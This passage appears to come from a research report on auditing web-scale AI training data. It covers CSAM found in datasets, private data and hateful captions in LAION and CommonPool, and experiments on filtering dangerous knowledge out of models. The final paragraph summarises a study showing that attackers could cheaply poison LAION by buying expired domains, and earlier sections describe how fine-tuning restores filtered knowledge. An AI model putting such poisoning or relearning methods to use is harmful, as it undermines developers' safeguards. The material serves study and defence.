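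The difference isn't surprising, because NudeNet's compilers had gathered nude pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and C3P had people look at images as well as running matching software. C3P's count is probably low too, since it did not search for unknown CSAM. A compiler who sets out to collect sexual images should expect a much worse problem than one who collects images of all kinds, and has less excuse for not checking.

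The NudeNet dataset had been available from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it reviewed, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier or model. New users could see that many respectable researchers had already used NudeNet and might well assume that one of them had checked it. Developers should not take a long list of citations as evidence that anyone has audited a dataset.

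Mark Russo, an independent app developer, exposed the problem while testing his own nudity detector. He unzipped NudeNet into his Google Drive, and on 31 July 2025 he lost access to his Google account, including 14 years of email and the services that ran his apps. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that he appealed the same day, explaining where the images had come from, and that Google rejected that appeal and a second one. He also reported the dataset to NCMEC and C3P, and his tip led C3P to investigate. Google restored his account only after a journalist asked about it. A Google spokesperson confirmed that the account had contained CSAM but said the review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

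Google banned Russo because of the upload, not because he reported CSAM, and 404 Media knew of no other developer whom Google had banned for using NudeNet. So his case does not show that developers who report CSAM are usually punished. Still, developers who read the story will learn that Russo, who reported the material, lost months of work, while hundreds of researchers who never checked suffered no known consequences. Access to scanning tools is also uneven. Google's scanner flagged the file soon after the upload, but Russo had no easy way to run a similar scan before he unzipped it.

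### A million false alarms at Amazon

Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, in an April letter that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in training data from the public web as possible CSAM in 2025. Amazon removed all of them before training and reported them to NCMEC. Staff later reviewed the flagged items and confirmed only 4,376. Amazon withdrew its reports of the other 1,093,671 (99.60%), which were false positives.

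Amazon's scanner may have classified almost every item correctly, even though 99.60% of the items it flagged were false alarms. Amazon says elsewhere only that it scanned "billions" of items. If the number was 2 billion, the software wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. At that total, only one item in 457,000 was confirmed CSAM, so even a small error rate among the harmless items produced about 250 false alarms for every true one.

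In general, if p is the share of items that are CSAM, s is the share of those that the scanner flags, and f is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake, the proportion of flags that are correct is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f).

On the assumed figures, ps is about 0.0000022 and f is about 0.00055, so about 0.4% of Amazon's flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, Amazon would have had to wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 457,000. If a scanner with the same f caught three-quarters of the harmful images in a collection like NudeNet, where about one image in 1,000 is harmful, more than half of its flags would be correct.

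Amazon also made f larger on purpose. It told reporters that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. This means it counted pictures as matches even when their hashes were not very close. In the celebrity photographs, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match in about 20 billion pairs at the stricter threshold. A scanner compares each picture with every hash on its list, so with a list of 10 million hashes, the same rate produces a false match for one picture in 2,000. At the looser threshold, it would be about one in 60. Ordinary web pictures resemble each other less than portraits do, and Amazon has not said which hashing software or list it used, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than reconstruct Amazon's scan.

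A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning a training set. Amazon removed about a million items out of billions, too few to noticeably affect a model, and caught some CSAM that a strict threshold would have missed. Amazon's mistake was to report the same flags to NCMEC as crimes without checking them.

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box on its form ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Newspapers and politicians took the total as evidence of vast numbers of AI-made abuse images. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made images. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blamed Amazon for sending so little information and NCMEC for using an ambiguous form and leaving the public misinformed for months.

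NCMEC told her that Amazon's reports had not included the files or even their hashes, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. It later told Grassley that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). Amazon argued that scanning training data could not produce as much detail as scanning its customers' accounts. That is true of suspects' names, since a crawler doesn't record who posted a picture, but Amazon could still have the picture's address. By August 2026 Amazon was including source addresses and having people review each match before reporting it (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026)).

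Amazon's 4,376 confirmed items are some of the best evidence of what a large crawl contains, because people looked at them. They also give some support to Thiel's view that LAION's count was low. For Amazon's rate to be as low as the one LAION measured, it would need to have scanned more than 11 billion items. Amazon may have scanned that many, and its figure includes videos, but a search that recognises altered copies should find more than a search for identical files.

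### What a match says about knowledge

Whoever receives an exact match knows that a particular file is illegal, and takes on the legal duties and dangers that come with knowing. A flag from a scanner like Amazon's doesn't provide that knowledge. Before the review, Amazon had a list of 1.1 million items, each with about a 0.4% chance of being CSAM, so it could not reasonably be said to know that any particular item was illegal. But it did know that the list was worth checking. A company that deliberately left such a list unreviewed to avoid learning which flags were right would be in a much weaker position than one that had no list.

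A match found by an outsider years later shows that the file was in the collection, but not that the compiler or developer knew about it. Whether they could have known depends on whether the image was on a list at the time and whether they could have got access to that list. LAION's matches come from the 2024 versions of the lists, and some of those hashes may be newer than the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that with help from a child-safety organisation, LAION could have filtered out "100% of all known samples" while building LAION-5B. That is too strong, because PhotoDNA seems to miss many altered copies, but LAION could have removed a large share of the known samples. LAION described about 1,000 of the links as "already well known".

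The time it took LAION when it tried is the best evidence of how hard this would have been. LAION received its first list from the IWF about nine weeks after taking the dataset down, and C3P's list about four weeks after that. The organisations may have moved faster because of the publicity, and there is no public record of how they would have responded to a small group of volunteers in 2021. But two or three months is a short delay for a dataset that developers would go on using for years.

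A clean scan supports a developer's claim that it believed its data contained no known CSAM, but how strongly depends on the type of hash. If PhotoDNA misses 24% of altered copies and the misses are independent, a collection with three altered copies of listed images has only about a 1.4% chance of passing. An exact-hash scan could easily miss all three. Neither scan tests for images that no one has reported, so a developer can't know from a clean scan alone that its data is free of CSAM.

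A developer should be suspicious if a scan of a very large collection finds no matches. At the rate LAION measured, a billion random web images would include about 380 that match the lists. If a scan of a billion unfiltered images finds none, the most likely explanation is that the software wasn't working or the list was too short. A careful developer would test the scanner before relying on the result.

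## Audits by classifier, sample and human reading

Auditors looking for leaked passports or hateful captions have to search the collection, run a classifier over it, or read a sample, because no organisation keeps a hash list of such material. These methods are slower and less exact than hash matching, but developers can use them without help from a child-protection organisation.

### Three words in LAION-400M

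*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) was the first published audit of a LAION dataset. It came out in October 2021, about two months after LAION announced LAION-400M and five months before it released LAION-5B. The researchers started with LAION's own search page, which used CLIP to find the pictures closest to a typed phrase. Users had already complained that it returned pornography for ordinary words. The researchers' searches for words such as "Asian", "Latina", "aunty" and "big" returned pictures from pornographic websites, including scenes of rape.

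Search results prove that the collection contains such pictures, but not how common they are, and CLIP's biases may have pushed them to the top. The researchers therefore downloaded the captions and links for all 414 million entries and selected the entries whose captions contained a given word. They counted how many of those also had a term such as "porn", "sex", "hot" or "adult" in the caption or web address.

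| Word in caption | Captions | Also had a listed term | Of those, tagged "NSFW" by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 |

LAION's tagger had marked only about 5% of these 25,201 entries "NSFW" and 59% "UNLIKELY". Some of the "UNLIKELY" tags were probably right, because the list of terms is crude. A caption for a nun costume in adult sizes would match "adult", and if the software matched letters inside longer words, "hot" would also have matched "photo". The researchers had also picked these search words because they kept returning pornography. The matches make up 0.006% of the collection, which is consistent with LAION's statement that less than 1% of it was sexual. But a low overall rate doesn't offer much reassurance if a third of the captions about South Asian people contain sexual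 terms, because a model learns what "desi" means from those captions.

After this audit, a developer could not plausibly claim that it had no warning about pornography in LAION's data, or that it had good reason to trust LAION's tags. The audit is weaker evidence that anyone knew about CSAM or private information, because it did not measure either.

Text researchers had been publishing similar warnings about Common Crawl, the source of LAION's links. Birhane and colleagues describe one team that ran a classifier over a billion web addresses from Common Crawl and put 155 million in categories the GDPR treats as sensitive. Luccioni and Viviano estimated that 4% to 5% of the documents they studied contained hate speech, or nearly 18% if a single hateful phrase was enough to count. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later audits found millions of email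 addresses, phone numbers, bank details and other private items in large text corpora, including C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl's text.

### Hateful captions in two datasets

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with the English part of LAION-5B, which is more than five times as large. They took 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, for a total of 3.2 million from the smaller and 12.8 million from the larger. The open-source classifier pysentimiento, trained to detect misogyny and racism, estimated the probabilities that each caption was hateful, that it targeted particular people, and that it was aggressive. A caption failed if any of the three probabilities was above 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger.

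The paper's main finding is that hateful content rose by "nearly 12%" with scale. This relative increase is a cautious figure because it compares the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error (0.304%) with the bottom of the larger dataset's (0.341%). The central estimates are 15% apart, which means about 46 more failing captions per 100,000 in the larger dataset. With samples this big, the difference is almost certainly real, but dataset size may not be the cause. LAION had also loosened its CLIP threshold from 0.30 to 0.28, and it may have drawn on worse parts of Common Crawl, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge.

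The classifier is a much larger source of error than the sampling. One of the paper's example captions is a headline complaining that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Pysentimiento assigned it a 90% probability of being hateful, though many readers would call it merely partisan. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how the tool performs on different varieties of English. The same classifier scored both datasets, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rate for either one.

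The audit also tested whether filtering by LAION's unsafe score, which depends only on the picture, removes hateful captions. Removing pictures that scored 0.5 or more would leave more than half of the hateful captions in place. About 6% of those pictures had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest, but the rest make up about 97% of the collection. Some of the worst captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures. A developer that filtered on the unsafe score alone therefore cannot cite that filtering as a reason to believe its captions were clean.

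The comparison also shows the risk of extrapolating from one dataset to another. Someone who had audited only LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million failing captions in the larger dataset, even using the top of the margin of error. The sample from the larger dataset implied at least 7.9 million. A margin of error accounts for chance in sampling a single dataset, but not for differences between datasets.

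### A thousandth of CommonPool

The most detailed of these audits, by Hong and colleagues, examined CommonPool, which has 12.8 billion entries and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. CommonPool's makers offer a random subset of 12.8 million entries, which the researchers downloaded in April 2025 with the default settings. The download failed for 21.4% of the links, although all of them had worked when the makers built the collection two years earlier. The website refused access in 19% of the failures. Some of those sites may have closed off pictures that earlier users had already copied.

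Nobody can read 12.8 million entries, so the researchers used software to choose which ones to examine. One program extracted any text that appeared in the pictures. Presidio, a Microsoft tool for detecting personal information, then searched that text and the captions. It flagged possible government ID numbers in about 4,100 captions, but it often mistakes random strings of digits for ID numbers, so the researchers counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

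The researchers found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driving licences, passports, American social security numbers and birth certificates, though most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities. One social security number appeared in a military document, which they traced to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different image-hosting site, so it would have stayed in the collection even if the owner had deleted the original post.

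For CVs they went further and estimated a total:

1. Software found terms such as "resume" or "curriculum vitae" in 3,770 pictures, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully.
2. The researchers threw out everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a CV or cover letter, which left 805.
3. They searched online for the people named and kept only those whose profile or press coverage matched the CV on at least three details, such as a middle name, job title or graduation year. That left 168.

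The subset is a thousandth of CommonPool, so the 168 CVs in it scale up to an estimated 168,000 in the full dataset. Chance alone would make a count of 168 vary by about its square root, or 13. Hong and colleagues allowed a margin of about two and a half times that in each direction, which is slightly wider than usual because they were making several estimates at once. This gave them a range of 136,000 to 200,000 CVs.

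Even the top of that range is probably too low, because it leaves out people with no public profile, CVs in languages the search did not cover, and CVs the software could not read. Counting all 805 documents would give about 800,000, although some of those might be convincing templates. Most of the 168 CVs listed contact details, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. People who post a CV want employers to read it, so this is a less clear-cut privacy violation than a leaked passport, but that reasoning does not extend to the children and referees named in the CV.

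### What the face-blurring missed

To protect people's privacy, CommonPool's makers ran a face detector called SCRFD over the pictures and published the position of every face it found. Their download tool blurs those faces unless the user turns the setting off. Hong and colleagues tested this by running Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. Rekognition detected a face in 1,445 pictures where SCRFD detected none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found real people in 854, drawings in 357 and no face at all in 234.

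At that rate, CommonPool has about 109 million pictures with real faces that SCRFD missed entirely (range 100 million to 119 million). Faces that both detectors missed would add to that. Most of the faces covered less than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name, and 48 showed a child. Scaled up, those 48 represent about 6 million pictures of children, though with a count that small the true number could easily be a quarter higher or lower.

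SCRFD flagged some 25,000 of the same 100,000 pictures, so it probably missed only a few per cent of those with faces. That is decent performance, but it still leaves a hundred million pictures with undetected faces. CommonPool's makers could have foreseen this, because their own test before release had shown that SCRFD missed 9.5% of faces. They had also noticed that models trained on the blurred pictures could still predict people's race and gender better than chance, and suggested undetected faces as one possible reason.

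Blurring also doesn't remove the information attached to a picture. Cameras often record a photograph's location, and the download tool saves it. About 102,000 pictures in the subset had a location field. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%, which would mean about 29 million pictures with coordinates across CommonPool. About 6% of the pictures with coordinates also had a person's full name in the file.

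A developer that uses CommonPool today therefore can't reasonably claim that the default blurring made the data anonymous. It can still say that it doesn't know which entries are passports, because the researchers disguised their examples so that nobody could trace the people in them. But they described their method in full, and most of the tools are free, so the developer could run the same search on its own copy. Hong and colleagues add that a regulator could treat an incomplete attempt at blurring as proof that the compiler knew about the risk. Doing that routinely would penalise compilers that tried to protect people, but not those that never considered blurring faces.

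### What CLIP filtering keeps and discards

Developers seldom train on all of CommonPool. The usual next step is to keep the 30% of entries whose captions fit their pictures best according to CLIP, and a developer might assume that a filter this severe also gets rid of most of the objectionable material. Four of the same researchers had tested that step a year earlier, on the same subset, in *Who's in and who's out?*

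Researchers sorted the websites behind about 400,000 CommonPool entries by type. Although CommonPool's makers had already filtered for sexual content, 4,104 of the entries came from sites that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, classes as pornographic, violent or otherwise unsuitable. CLIP filtering kept 1,038 of these, or 25%, compared with 30% of entries overall, so it was only slightly better at removing this material than discarding entries at random. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, so CLIP filtering increases the share of stock photos in the dataset.

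The researchers estimated that CommonPool has 129 million to 130 million entries from such sites. That range is too narrow, because a count of 4,104 can vary by about 3% either way through chance, which gives a range of roughly 127 million to 135 million. Many of the entries came from the same websites, which widens the range further. Only 211 of the 4,104 captions were sexually explicit, so the type of website is also a poor guide to the individual entry. Five of the explicit captions had words like "teen" and "schoolgirl", and the researchers decided not to look at the pictures. A developer that found such captions would have a short list of links to send for hash matching.

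CLIP filtering also excludes some groups more than others. English captions passed 48% of the time, far more often than captions in any other language. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, those that Rekognition labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Rekognition's labels are only guesses, and the filter may be responding to differences in captions between websites rather than to the people shown. Still, a developer that applies the filter is choosing whom to leave out, and since 2024 has had no good reason to think the choice is neutral.

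### Children's photographs

Human Rights Watch looked for particular children rather than trying to estimate a total. In June 2024 it reported that LAION-5B had links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children (Human Rights Watch, 2024). One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and the data in the file give both girls' names and the location of the hospital. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photographs the following month, including one of two boys, aged three and four, with their full names and the name of their preschool in Perth. Another was a frame from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in YouTube's search results.

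Human Rights Watch found 360 photographs of identifiable children from two countries in LAION-5B, and says it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, which is fewer than 5,850 pictures. It is surely right that its count is a significant undercount, but nobody can work out the true number from it, because the organisation was looking for these children rather than sampling at random. Treating the pictures it reviewed as a random sample would wrongly imply that at least 6% of the dataset, or more than 350 million pictures, are like the ones it found.

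The search gave LAION knowledge of specific items, which the audits by sample had not. LAION recorded receiving the links on 30 May 2024. By 1 June it had confirmed that the children's photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them, but on 9 July it had still not confirmed the removal, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). It published the cleaned dataset on 30 August. The delay matters less because LAION had withdrawn LAION-5B in December 2023 and so was not distributing the links in the meantime.

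LAION accepted only some of Human Rights Watch's 399 links as private, without giving figures or explaining what it had counted as sensitive. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) counts 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, and says LAION confirmed that sensitive information accompanied some of the photographs. Both accounts can be true, because LAION may have been looking for names and addresses, while Human Rights Watch also objected to the use of the children's faces. European law is closer to Human Rights Watch's position, since it treats a recognisable face as personal data even without a name.

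LAION also disputed that models could reproduce personal data word for word, and argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the photographs off the internet. Taking down Anna's photographs would help keep them out of future crawls, but it would not remove them from the copies that developers have already downloaded. Her parents would also first have to learn that she was in the dataset.

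Lohanimit and colleagues ran a similar directed search of LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds, which often have the mother's name, the hospital and the date printed on them. They compared the dataset's CLIP embeddings with those of 22 example pictures and 100 written descriptions, and also trained classifiers to recognise ultrasounds. They found 833 ultrasounds, some with names, locations or phone numbers. That is about one picture in half a million, so a random sample of 100,000 pictures would have had less than a one-in-five chance of including any.

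### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that a share *p* of a collection is material of a certain kind. The chance that *n* random pictures include none of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*. The audits supply the rates:

| Material | Rate | Random sample needed | Viewing time at one a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real face that CommonPool's blurring missed | 1 in 117 | 350 | 6 minutes |
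| Caption that failed the hate-speech test, LAION-5B in English | 1 in 290 | 870 | 15 minutes |
| CV of a traceable person, CommonPool | 1 in 76,000 | 230,000 | 64 hours |
| Pregnancy ultrasound, LAION-400M | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 410 hours |
| CSAM validated after the Stanford audit, LAION-5B | 1 in 5.8 million | 17 million | 4,800 hours |

One employee could find visible faces and hateful captions in a morning. If a developer that trained on web pictures says it didn't know they included private people or racist text, it is in effect admitting that nobody there looked at a thousand of them. Finding CVs would take one person nearly two weeks of full-time viewing, or much less with software that reads the text in pictures. Ultrasounds are rare enough that a developer could honestly miss them in a random sample, but it would find them if it searched for medical images.

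Viewing images at random is an impractical way to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). One person viewing full-time would need about 800 years to see all of LAION-5B, and more than two years to find one of its 1,008 validated CSAM images by chance. The viewer would also have to recognise the image as illegal, and might commit a crime by opening it.

An audit can also miss such a picture when it is in the sample. A random sample of 12.8 million pictures from LAION-5B, the number Hong and colleagues drew from CommonPool, would have an 89% chance of including at least one of the 1,008. But Presidio would not flag it, and a face detector would treat it like any other picture of a person. So a developer can fairly say that its spot checks turned up no CSAM, but it cannot offer them as a reason to believe there was none.

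All these audits were of public datasets. Human Rights Watch could search LAION's list only because it was open, and Taylor and colleagues note that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data. Outsiders can't audit a private crawl, but its owner can sample a thousand pictures from it in minutes. The owner should expect to find the same sorts of private and hateful material, even if the rates differ, unless it collects from much better websites than Common Crawl does.

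Some compilers have acted on these findings. *MONET* (2026) describes a new collection for training image generators, drawn mainly from datasets based on Common Crawl. Its makers used LAION's cleaned list to remove CSAM and dropped any picture that at least one of three classifiers flagged as sexual. They warn that offensive material may remain and that the pictures may show identifiable people, whose faces they do not blur. But they say the collection contains no confidential data, such as medical records, because everything came from public web sources or was generated by software. Hong and colleagues had already found a public picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

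## Experiments on filtering out dangerous material

A developer that finds CSAM in its training data has to get rid of it, but it can usually keep a virology paper it knows is dangerous, because most text that could help people build weapons or break into computer networks is lawful to hold. University libraries stock journals that publish such papers, and security firms publish software flaws so that people will fix them. However, governments restrict classified documents, and in Britain it is an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist.

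### Intent, foreseeability and promises

The nearest American offence, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, concerns teaching rather than possession. It covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, and carries up to 20 years in prison. Someone who teaches others to make or use one of these, or distributes information about how to do it, is guilty in either of two situations:

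1. They intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence.
2. They give it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The knowledge that matters under section 842(p) is about people's plans. A developer that copies ten thousand virology papers from the web has no violent purpose and doesn't know what any one user of its model is planning. It may be certain that a few of its millions of users mean harm, but the second situation the section covers requires knowledge about a particular recipient. Scanning the training data would therefore make almost no difference to the developer's position under the section.

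The expectation that developers know about dangerous text rests mainly on negligence law and on their own promises. A victim who sued for negligence would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury as a result. The harm must be of a kind that a reasonable developer would have foreseen, and foreseeing it takes only general knowledge of what a crawl picks up. How much care is reasonable depends partly on what the precautions cost.

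Large developers would struggle to call the risk unforeseeable, because they have described it themselves. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "could not rule out" that its Claude Opus 4 model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make such weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, commits it to reducing that risk. A court can compare a company's voluntary policy with what the company did, even though the policy is not a law.

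### Taking biology out of a language model

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a developer can prevent a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training text. They trained several models from scratch, one on the full collection of text and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

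The filter had two stages. The first searched every document for technical terms and flagged less than 10% of documents. The second, which was optional, used a small classifier to check whether the flagged documents were really about biological threats. In the data for the last phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. For the strictest version of the filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main collection.

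The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing as the training, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $9,000. This estimate excludes the expert work behind the filter, which the researchers built with an existing set of documents on biological risks. Those documents came from a project whose datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make.

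O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, so filtering gives much less protection once a model can search the web.

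Anthropic's experiment, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had more modest results. Filtering lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third, with no significant loss on the tests of harmless knowledge. The unfiltered model contained little harmful knowledge to begin with, so this is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

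Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's test score can be misleading. Nobody had labelled real documents as harmful or harmless, so they tested all but one of their six kinds of classifier on documents that an AI model had written. The classifier that scored best took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less compute. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. To find out whether a filter works, developers have to train a model on the filtered data and test it, which takes far more compute than running the filter.

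### How much a filter can miss

A model probably won't learn virology from one paper that a filter misses, whereas even one missed CSAM image is illegal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied how good a filter has to be. It used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because its models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real dangerous abilities.

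The researchers compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. Removing whole documents made the largest model about as bad at predicting medical text as a model trained on unfiltered data with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the medical words and phrases made it about as bad as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. Both methods worked better on larger models. Even a poor classifier could filter well if the researchers set it to remove more text, though this made the model somewhat worse at related subjects such as biology. The imperfection of filters therefore doesn't excuse a developer from filtering dangerous text.

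The results in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) are less encouraging about how long the effect lasts. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered out medical text, using models of up to about a billion parameters. After filtering alone, their largest model needed further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model to do badly on medical text while it learned everything else, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as much.

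The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably partly because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, while the biology questions required facts. The models also differed in size, and Glarou and Jaggi removed a much broader subject. Filtering clearly has an effect, but a developer that releases its model's weights (the file of parameters, which lets anyone train the model further) should not assume the missing knowledge is gone for good.

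### From test scores to harm

A victim would need to prove much more than any of these experiments measured. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as facts, but O'Brien and colleagues say their questions test only factual knowledge. None of the studies compared what people could do with a filtered model to what they could do with an unfiltered one. If the attacker could have read the same paper in a library, the victim would also have to show that the model made a difference.

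The benchmarks may also understate how much filtering harms a model. A model that knows no virology is less useful to someone developing a vaccine, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. In a negligence case, the experiments are good evidence on whether developers could have taken a precaution without too great a burden. For dangerous biology in text, such a precaution has been available since at least August 2025. The experiments can't establish whether the law requires developers to take it.

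Outsiders can seldom tell which developers have filtered dangerous material out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text before training, but none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it had checked the results.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering may work less well against hacking, which depends on ordinary programming skill as well as specialised facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says that the model scored 81% on Moonshot's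 own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, which lowered its score from 90.5% to 81%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. Moonshot evidently knew about the risk and acted on it, but still released a model that was much better at hacking than its last one. It also planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November, which would let others train it further.

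Developers can find cybersecurity text fairly easily. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, filtered a large collection of web text and found about 125 million candidate documents, with some 90 billion tokens. The aim was to collect training data, but a developer could use a similar filter to remove such documents. Most of that text is probably harmless or useful to defenders, so removing all of it would be a crude solution.

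*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that another Chinese developer, Z.ai, by contrast, deliberately added data and practice tasks that rewarded its GLM-5.3 model for finding security flaws. Z.ai then delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. A developer that adds such material on purpose can't later blame its model's abilities on scraped data it didn't examine.

### Why filters leave children in

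Photographs of children are another kind of lawful material that developers may want to remove. Image models can combine what they learned from separate pictures, so a model may be able to produce CSAM even if its developer removed every illegal image from the training data. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow such recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

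Their study, led by a researcher at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, asked whether a developer could actually do this. They tested more than 20 automated methods of detecting children on pictures that people had labelled by hand. About 10,000 came from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M that shows human faces. These are the results for the methods that found the most children:

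| Sample | What the method examined | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face | Picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| LAION-Face | Picture and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Also using the captions halved the number of children missed in CC3M but tripled the false positives. Even with the best method, a photograph like Anna's would have about a 6% chance of getting through. If 7% of the 2.3 billion pictures on LAION's English list show children, as in CC3M, that method would miss about 10 million of them. Filtering the whole of LAION-Face removed more than a quarter of its pictures and still left an estimated 519,000 that showed children.

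Filtering pictures this way also takes much more computation than filtering text. At 0.17 seconds a picture, the method that did best on CC3M would need about 110,000 chip-hours for LAION's English list. Creţu and colleagues put the training of early Stable Diffusion at tens of thousands of chip-hours, so filtering the data could take more computation than training the model. A developer could probably reduce the filtering time considerably by first setting aside pictures with no people in them, which make up 58% of CC3M.

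Researchers tested filtering by training image models with and without it, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. Filtering made such pictures harder to produce, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user", as Creţu says in Koltermann (2026), *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. The study concludes that filtering offers no protection for models with public weights. As a side effect, the filtered models drew noticeably older women without babies when asked for a "mother".

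A substitute can't show exactly how hard it would be to produce real CSAM, and the researchers' models were much smaller than commercial ones. The detection figures are more reliable because they come from counting errors on labelled pictures. A company that has pledged to filter out images of children should know that its filter will miss some, and it can estimate how many by checking a labelled sample. Koltermann reports Creţu's complaint that many companies support the recommendations without saying which measures they use or how well those measures work.

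### Material that somebody planted

Filters and audits mostly look for material that ended up in a crawl by accident, but someone could also put it there deliberately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could do this by buying expired domains that lists like LAION's still link to. The paper estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60.

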